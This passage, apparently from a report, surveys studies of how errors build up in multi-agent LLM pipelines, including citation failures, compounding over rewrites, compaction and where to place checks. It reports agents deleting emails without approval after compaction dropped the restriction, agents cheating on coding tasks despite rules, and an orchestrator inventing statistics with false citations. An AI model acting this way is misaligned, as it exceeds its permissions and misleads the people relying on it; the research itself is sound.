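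Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories in February 2026, typically within a day of publication. The best four chose the right answer over 90% of the time. (In a smaller test without answer options, the best systems' accuracy fell by 11–13%.) More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot found the wrong page or failed to find relevant content. When it found the right page, it almost always gave the right answer.

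These results don't contradict the broadcasters' findings. Each of Suzgun and colleagues' questions asks for a detail from one article, such as a date or a place, so a chatbot can score well without combining two articles. One of the broadcasters' harder questions, "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", requires describing several events and how they are connected.

Chatbots still made errors on broader questions in 2026. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. The fact-checking charity Full Fact repeatedly asked leading chatbots 22 questions and got reliable answers to many of them. But its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says that several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, which is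 another example of the mixed-populations error.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

The broadcasters rated finished answers, which doesn't reveal whether the search, the notes or the final writing went wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separated these steps in three deep research systems by recording what each agent received and produced. The systems were MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, the top three open-source systems on a public leaderboard in May 2026.

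All three divide the work similarly. A *searcher* condenses web pages, a *researcher* turns the results into notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* produces the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters for the orchestrator to edit.

Hirsch and colleagues compare each sentence with the material its own agent received. They treat that material as correct, so the test never blames an agent for an inherited error. This is also easier than comparing a sentence with what may be hundreds of full web pages. A model judge, GPT-5 mini, goes through the following steps and stops at the first failure:

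1. It finds every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a *hallucination*.
2. It sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*.

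For example, a researcher's note quoted Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders and linked to it. The orchestrator paraphrased the quotation and dropped the link, leaving an uncited output. In another report, the notes attributed figures on central banks' reserves to one World Bank document, but the orchestrator cited a different one, so the citations were insufficient. Sentences with these errors may well be true, but a reader cannot confirm them from the citations.

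The searchers also copy short extracts (snippets) from pages. For those, the judge only asks whether the full page supports the extract.

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each, which gave between 110 and 200 usable items per agent. This table shows the percentage with an error:

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
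| Copy snippets from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Summarize one page | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Summarize all the results of a search | 62.0 | – | – |
| Write research notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Draft chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Produce the final report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents that worked on a single page made far fewer errors than the one that summarized all the results of a search, even though each search returned only three pages. The 0.9% is a single error in 110 sentences. The number of pages may not explain the whole difference, because Tavily, a commercial search service, produced the multi-page summaries, while different models produced the others.

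The model clearly affects the error rate. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit both summarize one page at a time, yet TrajectoryKit's error rate is about 16 times as high. TrajectoryKit runs gpt-oss-20b, a small model with downloadable weights, while MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano.

Differences between roles are hard to interpret for the same reason. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 for the orchestrator and the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B for the researcher. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 for the orchestrator, GPT-5 mini for the researcher and the reporter, and GPT-5 nano for the searcher. In AI-Q, hallucinations made up 31% of the orchestrator's errors and 79% of the researcher's. In MS-Agent, none of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, compared with 92% of the researcher's. Hirsch and colleagues think the orchestrators' stronger models are a plausible explanation, but they haven't run the same system with one model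 in every role.

TrajectoryKit comes closest to that experiment because it uses gpt-oss-20b throughout. Its error rate rises from 14.9% for summaries of one page to 50.0% for research notes and 92.5% for the final report. Most errors at every stage are hallucinations. This suggests that combining material is harder than condensing it, even for the same model. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as the length of the input, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

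Using a strong model doesn't eliminate hallucinations. If 30.9% of the sampled sentences in AI-Q's final reports had an error and 31% of those errors were hallucinations, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in about one in ten sentences. The same calculation for the researcher gives more than half of sentences. These rates cover only sentences that need a citation, and they include sentences that are mostly supported by their input.

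All of these figures depend on the judge. To test it, Hirsch and colleagues had two annotators label each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The judge chose the same label as the people for 76% of the sentences (95% confidence interval about 63% to 86%). The annotators also disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.62 between the judge and the final human labels. A judge this fallible cannot reliably distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 6%, but its mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap between 15% and 62%.

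### Tracing errors in the final report

An agent's error does not harm readers if the orchestrator never uses the sentence containing it. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also worked backwards from the finished reports. They first measured *citation recall*, the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. For each sentence that failed, they tested the orchestrator first. If it had represented its input correctly, they tested the agent that had supplied the supporting passage, and continued backwards until they found an error or reached a web page.

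| System | Citation recall | Errors from the orchestrator | Errors from other agents | Hallucinations among all errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 15.3% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 47.4% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 0% | 95% |

AI-Q's errors other than hallucinations involved citations. MS-Agent's recall was low partly because its agents refer to their notes by internal codes, and some of these codes remained in the final report, where they mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit's failures are more serious, because its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to sources that didn't contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of quality, so a good overall score is weak evidence that a report's facts are supported.

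AI-Q's orchestrator caused most of the errors in the final reports, even though it made fewer errors per sentence than the researcher. One reason is that every sentence in the report passes through the orchestrator, while many of the researcher's sentences go unused.

The order of the tests also affects the count, because the search starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first error. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator's error is counted. A perfect orchestrator could therefore remove less than 84.7% of the errors, since some of those sentences may also contain an error from another source.

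When the orchestrator faithfully copies an upstream error, the result can look convincing. In one AI-Q run, a search summary stated that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into joint databases, though none of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim and added links to real articles about the office. The orchestrator summarized the researcher's note accurately and kept the links. The last two agents both passed their tests, but the reader received an invented claim that cited real news articles.

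In another run, the researcher invented commands for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud service and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator shortened this to a vaguer sentence about scheduled limits, which was harder to recognize as false because it left out the invented commands.

### Two simple changes

Hirsch and colleagues separately tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 research questions. The first replaced the researcher's notes with snippets from the pages the notes cited, which lowered the error rate in the orchestrator's inputs from 70.8% to 3.8%. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

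This table gives the results with their standard errors. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany.

| Version of AI-Q | Report quality | Citation recall | Citation precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 |
| Added instruction | 52.6 ± 0.6 | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 |

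Both changes raised recall by about five points without lowering the quality score. The gains are encouraging but uncertain, because if the three sets of results were independent, the standard error of each difference would be 5 to 6 points, about as large as the gain. The versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a clearer result, but Hirsch and colleagues do not report one.

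The added instruction seems to have improved the citations more than the facts. Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but hallucinations rose from about 30% to 40%. Combining these shares with the recall figures gives a rough estimate of nine orchestrator hallucinations per 100 sentences both before and after the change. This makes sense, since an instruction to use only cited information doesn't prevent a model from misrepresenting it. Systems that bind each sentence to particular source passages restrict the model more tightly.

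### Why citation figures differ

Other studies of deep research systems report anything from 40% to 94% for the accuracy of citations, often for different systems. Much of the variation comes from what they count. Suppose a report has ten sentences that need a citation, and seven of them have one each. The source fully supports five of the seven, partly supports one and doesn't support the last. The same report can then receive several scores:

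| Measure | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations that give at least partial support | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Citations that give full support | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Sentences with full support | 5 of 10 | 50% |

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses the most generous of these measures for precision and the strictest for recall. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) reports the share with full support, along with an average in which full support counts as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1. The example would average 0.57 on that scale. *ResearcherBench* (2025) separately scores how well the sources support the cited claims and what share of all claims have a citation.

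On the same 50 questions, AI-Q's citation precision was 87.6% and its recall was 64.5%, mainly because a missing citation lowers recall but not precision. The high figures in other studies usually measure something closer to precision. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. That measure covers only whether the cited page supports the claim, so it misses claims with no citation.

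The same paper cites a lower result from DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on what people ask Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. DRACO's tasks come from ten fields, and its grading rubrics include penalties, most of all in medicine and law, so a 65% score for citation quality doesn't simply mean that 65% of the citations were correct.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) measures citation accuracy as the share of a text's citations that are accurate, and Rasheed and colleagues report that accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The paper also measures thoroughness, the share of all possible correct citations that the text includes. In a worked example, one answer has four accurate citations out of seven, but its sources could have supported ten accurate ones, so it scores 57% for accuracy and 40% for thoroughness. Low thoroughness isn't necessarily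 a fault, because a sentence that three sources support may need only one citation.

The judge's instructions also affect the score. The prompt that Hirsch and colleagues adapted for testing support counts a claim as "fully supported" if *most* of its information has support. A judge that follows it could pass "The drug reduces falls by 22% in adults over 65" even though the wording in the trial report is "may reduce". The prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) requires the judge to preserve all conditions, dates, denominators and qualifications, and to count support for only one component of a claim as partial. Statement 17 without its "may" should fail that test, so a system graded this way will probably score lower for the same text.

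Studies also differ in how they treat pages they cannot open. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that 3–13% of the web addresses that models cited were fabricated. A study that skips addresses it cannot open will miss these and make the citations look better than they are. Counting every unreachable page as an error can make them look worse, since a real page may have moved or be behind a paywall. Hirsch and colleagues avoided the problem by saving each page when the system retrieved it and ignoring citations to pages the system had never retrieved.

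A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that they consistently linked to working, relevant pages, but every provider did worst on whether those pages supported the facts cited. When the agents searched more, factual accuracy fell while the links stayed just as good. A team that responds to a doubtful report by having its agents gather more sources may therefore get more working links but less accurate claims.

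## Estimating how errors add up over several rewrites

A claim in a deep research report may pass through a searcher, a researcher and an orchestrator before anyone reads it. In the hospital, statement 17 goes from the signed list into an English briefing, which is then translated into Spanish. If each rewrite damages only a few claims, the total number damaged depends on how many rewrites there are and whether the later ones damage as many as the first.

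### A constant error rate

The simplest model assumes that every rewrite damages the same share *q* of the claims that are still intact, and that no later rewrite repairs them. The share that survives *n* rewrites is then

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

An earlier section used this formula for the chance that a briefing has no introduced errors. In that section *n* was the number of claims, but here it is the number of rewrites.

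| Claims damaged per rewrite | Intact after 2 | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 2% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

If each rewrite introduces errors into 1% of claims, 98% of the hospital's claims reach the Spanish briefing intact. But each Spanish briefing has 40 claims that are rewritten twice, which gives 80 chances for an error. If errors are independent, only 45% of the Spanish briefings have no introduced errors, compared with 67% of the English ones, which are rewritten only once.

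The total share of damaged claims can't exceed the sum of the rewrites' error rates, even if those rates differ. Five rewrites at 1% each damage at most 5% of the claims. So a small error rate adds up to a large one only over many steps, or if some step is much worse than the one the team measured.

The formula often overestimates the damage in long chains because some claims are more fragile than others. Suppose that half of the claims are safe and each rewrite damages 10% of the rest that are still intact. The first rewrite damages 5% of all claims, and if that rate stayed constant, 36% would be intact after 20 rewrites. But 56% would be intact, because safe claims make up a growing share of those that remain, so the rate falls with each rewrite.

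### Twenty edits to the same document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured the damage over a long chain of edits by giving models pairs of edits that cancel out. In one pair, the model splits an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original accounts. Each edit takes place in a new session, so the original isn't in the model's context when it reverses the first edit.

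The test covers 52 kinds of document, including Python code, recipes and music notation. Each of 19 models made 20 edits (10 round trips) to each document. A program written for each kind of document compares the result with the original. The recipe program penalizes a change from 200 g of butter to 800 g, but not a change to 0.2 kg. The best three models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%.

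This table compares some of the scores with what the simple formula predicts from the first round trip:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |

Every model did better than the formula predicts. For GPT-5.4, the formula is nearly right for the first three round trips, but then the losses slow down. After 100 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 58.7, whereas a constant rate of loss would have left it at about 5. The first round trip is also a poor guide to which model will score best later. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after the first round trip but finished 16 points apart.

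Most of the loss in individual documents comes from a few large failures, although the averages suggest gradual wear. Laban and colleagues found that round trips that lost at least 10 points account for about 80% of the total loss. With GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had such a failure in the first round trip. If every run had faced that same risk in every round trip, about 78% would have had at least one by the end, but only 55.2% did. Some documents therefore seem much riskier than others, which would help explain why the losses slow down. The losses may also slow down because most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the models had to repeat some.

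As with back-translation, the second step of a round trip can undo an error from the first and so hide it, and the score doesn't show which edit caused a loss. A model could also score perfectly by changing nothing, so Laban and colleagues checked separately that the models attempted the edits. The method can't test summarizing, because nobody can rebuild a report from its summary. Each program weights the parts of a document differently, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the claims are false.

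The result also depends on document length, irrelevant documents and tool use. With documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word), GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits. With 10,000 tokens, it scored 59.9. In the main test, where each task came with irrelevant documents, it scored 71.5. Removing those documents raised the score to 77.8, while giving the model basic tools for handling files and running code lowered it to 68.3.

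OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The models in the table now have successors, so the best current ones probably lose less than 25%.

### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) translate short English texts into another language and back, for up to 100 rounds. One news story was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus in the story had been fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it.

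Factual accuracy in news articles fell roughly five times as fast when they were translated through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because the models were trained on less Thai.

In their most complicated chain, each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, only about 5% of the facts were still right. By the simple formula, that means losing about 6% of the remaining facts in each translation, so a modest error rate can destroy most of the facts over enough steps. But few real pipelines translate a text 50 times, and these models are much weaker than current ones.

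Accuracy also depended on the sampling temperature. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy in the French chain dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. A model that always picks its most likely next word gives the same output for the same input, so a chain that returns to an earlier sentence will repeat itself from then on. When they asked one model to rephrase "We begin with a prologue" repeatedly, it alternated between "begin" and "start".

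Once a chain has settled like this, further rewrites do no more damage, but they don't undo the damage from the early steps. Not every chain settles, as Belem and colleagues showed with radiology sentences.

### Six handoffs with almost no loss

A strong model with a narrower task can avoid nearly all of this. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested handoffs in which one agent briefs the next. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task, when it was due and what was forbidden. Over six handoffs, separate calls to the same model each restated the previous message, with instructions to pass on everything. A separate call to a strong model then tried to answer twelve questions using only the last message.

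The strong model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in all five message formats that Zeng tried. When told to write ordinary prose that conveyed all the facts and kept names and numbers exact, it preserved every fact. Giving each agent some analysis to do before it passed the message on changed the results by less than two percentage points.

A very small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, preserved only 61–82%. Its results also show how misleading it can be to measure one step and extrapolate:

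| Format (small model) | Facts right after 1 handoff | Predicted after 6 | Actual after 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose with the instruction to be exact | 96% | 79% | 82% |
| JSON, a format with labelled fields | 80% | 26% | 75% |

The formula works well for prose but fails for JSON, because the small model had difficulty sorting the facts into fields but could easily copy the fields afterwards. A team should therefore measure the first step of a chain separately from the later ones.

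Zeng also planted errors in the small model's chains. After the third handoff, a program replaced a task owner's name with a false one, for instance "Felix Okafor" with "Hassan Petrov". The false name remained after the sixth handoff in 83–100% of the chains, depending on the format. True names survived about as often, at 86–100%. The planted errors had no detectable harmful effect on the other eleven facts.

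So a chain that copies faithfully also preserves the errors it inherits. But nothing else in Zeng's briefs could have revealed that the name was wrong. A model might be better at catching an error that contradicts the rest of the text, but Zeng did not test this.

### Passing on only part of the material

Zeng's agents passed on everything, but many pipelines deliberately pass on less. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects accuracy on math problems, using chains of three or four model calls. Each stage received either only the previous stage's output or that output plus the original problem. Both versions used the same models and instructions, so the difference in accuracy shows how much was lost in the handoffs.

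The largest loss in the main comparison was 40.5 percentage points. Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of the problems in one test when its stages received only each other's messages, and 55.5% when they also received the problem. It solved 79.5% when it did everything in a single call.

The loss depended heavily on what the first stage passed on. It averaged 15.2 points when that stage listed only "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", and 3.9 points when it restated the problem more fully. A list of quantities can omit how they are related. If Ann has three more apples than Ben, for example, the entry "3 apples" omits that 3 is a difference. In one set of chains, adding "every relationship stated between them" to the instruction cut Gemma's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0 and also reduced the loss for the other eight models tested.

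Giving the original problem to every stage typically closed 63% of the gap between the chain and a single call. Giving the stages a version with nearly all its words blanked out closed none of the gap, so the benefit came from the problem's content rather than the longer input. Giving them half of the problem closed almost none of it.

Bu and colleagues found that if only one stage can see the original problem, it should be the stage just after the loss. In one Gemma chain, restoring the problem at every stage recovered 25.0 points of accuracy. Restoring it only at the stage just after the loss recovered 23.5 points, while restoring it only at the stage before the loss lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. An early stage that sees the whole problem still has to pass its work through the same narrow list.

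These experiments used models with up to 24 billion parameters, and losses were smaller on the one non-mathematical task that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly. In math, one missing relationship can also make the whole answer wrong.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found a similar loss in ordinary prose. They tracked 26 details in a 195-word invented news story as Gemini 3 Flash relayed it 100 times. In each call, they told the model to share "the important parts" with the next agent. On average, 34% of the details survived. Nearly all the loss came in the first 20 relays, after which the text settled at about nine details. The city's name always survived, but half the hedges were gone after a single relay.

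Readers may not notice what the rewrites leave out. In follow-up experiments, people rated texts that had passed through such chains of rewrites as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

### Is copying safe and transforming dangerous?

Zeng proposes that losses are heavy when the stages of a chain transform the content or the model is weak, and that a strong model told to copy loses very little. For contrast, Zeng cites a delegation experiment in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages.

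Bu and colleagues provide the best support for this idea, because they changed one instruction while keeping the model and the problems the same. Ghafouri and Ferrara's result also fits, since their model had to choose what was important and Zeng's did not. But their chains were much longer than Zeng's, and they used a different model and different texts.

The distinction between copying and transforming is too simple, though. Turning prose into labelled fields is a transformation, and Zeng's strong model did it with hardly any loss. Laban and colleagues' models also had to preserve everything, yet even the best lost a lot. Their documents ran to thousands of tokens, while Zeng's messages had fewer than 200. Tasks that reorganized a whole document, such as splitting and merging it, were also harder than local changes. Keeping messages short and edits light may therefore protect the content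 as much as the instruction to copy does.

Zeng's questions also had exact answers, such as a name, a number, or yes/no. They didn't test whether a tentative finding was still tentative after six handoffs. Since paraphrasing alone often changes how certain a claim sounds, a chain could preserve every name and number in the hospital's list and still lose the "may" in statement 17.

The evidence supports the narrower rule that a strong model can pass short, explicit facts through several handoffs almost without loss if its instructions tell it to keep them all. The hospital's briefing doesn't meet those conditions, because the second model merges and drops statements, some of which are hedged. A direct test would have one strong model copy a set of documents in one chain and condense the same documents in another, but none of these studies did this.

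### What a later stage cannot restore

Bu and colleagues had to bring back the original problem because the later stages could not reconstruct it. Information theory has a general result about this, the *data processing inequality*. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to agents that pass messages. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full material and *M* a message that an agent writes from *C*. Then

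*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

Here *I* is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the material it came from does.

Anyone who has the full material could write the same message from it and then do whatever the message's reader would do, so they can always do at least as well as that reader, and often better.

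If the briefing says "older patients", the signed list might have said "adults over 65" or "adults over 50". No translator, however skilled, can tell from the briefing which age limit is right. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, for example, they asked the model to rewrite the message for a human reader after the last relay, and the average number of surviving details went from 8.7 to 8.8.

The inequality applies only when the later stage has no other access to the source, such as through training data that included the trial report. Even then, a later stage can correct an error that the remaining text reveals, such as a total that doesn't match its parts.

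A shorter text can still work better in practice. The inequality compares the best possible uses of each text, but real models overlook things in long ones. A good summary can help a model that would have missed the important passage, even though the summary contains less. Tran and Kiela accept this point, but in their tests on multi-step reasoning questions, a single agent usually matched or beat a team with the same total reasoning budget.

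Adding a reviewer to the end of a chain helps with only some errors. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) divides an agent's risk of failure into two parts: the risk that remains even with the best use of the available information, and the extra risk from using that information badly. Rereading the same reports can reduce only the extra risk, but going back to the sources can reduce the rest.

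In one example, a service center can handle 11 of its 12 appointments itself and needs an outside provider for the other. If the reports leave out the provider's name, the coordinator won't find it no matter how often they recheck the schedule, but can find it by checking the provider's record once.

### When an agent loses its own instructions

The same kind of loss can affect the rules an agent works under. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the software usually has a model summarize the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. An agent writing a long report might start with the instruction to use only signed statements and, after a few hours, be working from a summary that omits it.

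In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a message told it to continue but didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had omitted the restriction. Repeating the restriction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

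In a larger test with several kinds of instruction, the compaction methods that Wang and colleagues tried kept only 17% of the instructions on average. Much of that test used smaller models and histories made by joining unrelated conversations, which may have made the instructions easier to lose.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on long programming tasks. One task had three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, although the software explicitly instructed the models to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

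Missing rules don't necessarily lead to violations. In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why it started.

The effect is easy to miss because the agent can keep working normally. For the two models that can hold the most text, compacting earlier and more often barely changed the task scores. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can reread the files it has written to see what it was building, but a rule given in the conversation may not be recorded anywhere else.

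They found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost 6.2% of the users' requests for features, but 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do. Overall, 81% of the instructions survived, far more than in Wang and colleagues' test.

The data processing inequality suggests fixing this by keeping the rules where summarizing can't remove them. Wang and colleagues built a component that records such rules separately and attaches them to every summary. With this component, more than 90% of the rules survived, and the models followed them in 93–96% of the tests.

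## Deciding where the checks go

The hospital checks only the list of statements, before the writing starts. It could instead check the finished briefing, or add *boundary checks*, which test what each stage passes to the next. The best choice depends on where the errors come from and how many of them each check finds.

### The case for checking late

Network engineers have faced the same choice. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disks, processors, software or network could damage the file on the way. One plan is to protect every step. The other is to store a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, and recalculate it from the copy on the second computer's disk. If the two numbers differ, the program sends the file again.

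The program needs this final check however reliable the network is, because the disks and software at either end can still fail. The check also catches damage from any step, including steps nobody thought to protect. Saltzer and colleagues argue that only the application at the two ends can fully guarantee a correct copy, which they call the *end-to-end argument*.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at M.I.T. that verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, the computers that connected its local networks. Programmers assumed that this kept their data safe, but nothing protected the data while a gateway copied it within its memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings. Like that gateway, the hospital's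 rewriter changes the material after it has been checked, and nobody checks it again.

The argument still allows early checks that reduce retries. Suppose a network loses one message in 100. A file of 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, so the program needs about 2.7 attempts on average. A file of 500 messages would need about 150. Some error correction inside the network is clearly worthwhile, although it needn't be perfect. Saltzer and colleagues treat this correction as a question of performance, because the final check already ensures correctness.

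That last point depends on how good the final check is. A checksum takes very little computation and misses almost no errors, but a person who compares a briefing with a trial report will miss some. Earlier checks remove errors that this person might otherwise miss, so in a writing pipeline they improve accuracy as well as saving money. Retrying is also less dependable, because a model may repeat its mistake.

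Checking late avoids some wasted work. If the briefing uses only 15 of the 40 statements on the list, a pharmacist who checks the whole list first verifies 25 that no nurse will read.

### The case for checking early

An early check can stop an error before other stages build on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model read the records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems and identify the earliest error that led to each failure. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those runs.

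In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. But the study covers only failed runs, so it would have excluded any run in which the agents found and fixed their mistake. The flagged runs still illustrate that an early warning doesn't help unless it leads to a fix.

Early checks also make it easier to find the stage at fault. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies chains in which each stage makes good and bad earlier work harder to tell apart. In these chains, final results provide exponentially less information about a stage the further back it is. In a 50-stage semiconductor process with 10,000 test wafers, a final test might be enough, or the factory might need at least one intermediate checkpoint, depending on how quickly the stages obscure earlier faults. Checkpoints should be evenly spaced if every stage obscures earlier faults equally,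 and otherwise closer together where information disappears fastest.

Emadi's results are about learning which stage causes failures from many pass-or-fail outcomes, and someone who can compare a briefing with its sources has much more information than that. But the advice on spacing checks still suits the hospital. The writing stage loses more information than the others because it merges and drops statements, and the statements are easiest to check just before it.

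### Comparing the errors that remain

As before, if a share *p* of the claims is false at the start and the rewriter corrupts a share *q*, an upstream check with recall *r*₁ leaves a share of false claims of about

*p*(1 − *r*₁) + *q*

Suppose the hospital skips that check and compares the finished briefing with the trial report instead. The briefing contains both inherited and introduced errors, about *p* + *q* in all, and this check can find either kind. If its recall is *r*₂, it leaves

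(*p* + *q*)(1 − *r*₂)

The upstream check removes *pr*₁ and the downstream check removes (*p* + *q*)*r*₂. The downstream check is therefore better when

*r*₂/*r*₁ > *p*/(*p* + *q*)

The right-hand side is the share of errors in an unchecked briefing that came from its inputs. If the rewriter introduces many of the errors, a downstream check can catch more errors than an input check, even with much lower recall.

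With both checks, and if the errors that one misses are no harder than average for the other, the share left is

(*p*(1 − *r*₁) + *q*)(1 − *r*₂)

Suppose the pharmacist finds 90% of the errors on the list, a reader of the finished briefing finds 50%, and the rewriter corrupts 3% of claims. The table shows the false claims left in the briefing:

| False claims before any check | Upstream check only | Downstream check only | Both |
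| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4% | 6.5% | 2% |
| 2% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

In both rows *r*₂/*r*₁ is 0.56. When 10% of the extracted claims are false, 77% of the errors are inherited, and the upstream check catches more errors. When 2% are false, only 40% of the errors are inherited, and the downstream check catches more despite its lower recall. The two checks catch the same number when 3.75% of the claims are false. A hospital that switches to a better extraction model may therefore need to move some of its checking to the end, unless the new model also writes the briefing and introduces fewer errors there.

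### Which text to check against

The downstream check in these calculations uses the trial report. A check against the signed list can't find inherited errors. If the list says 32% where the report says 22%, a briefing that says 32% agrees with the list perfectly. Such a check reduces only the rewriter's errors and leaves

*p*(1 − *r*₁) + *q*(1 − *r*₂)

At the same 50% recall, that is 2.5% in the first case and 1.7% in the second, compared with 2% and 1.6% for a check against the report. Without the pharmacist's earlier check, it would be 11.5% and 3.5%.

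But recall probably won't be the same. Finding one statement among 40 is easier than finding a result in a long report, so a reader with the list may catch more. If the recall against the list is *r*₃, the list is the better reference when

*r*₃/*r*₂ > 1 + *p*(1 − *r*₁)/*q*

In the first case, the reader would have to find more than 67% of the introduced errors with the list, compared with 50% of all errors with the report. In the second case, 53% would be enough. The list is therefore a good reference for most sentences after a thorough upstream check. The report is worth opening for anything not on the list and for claims that could do serious harm.

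### When checks miss the same errors

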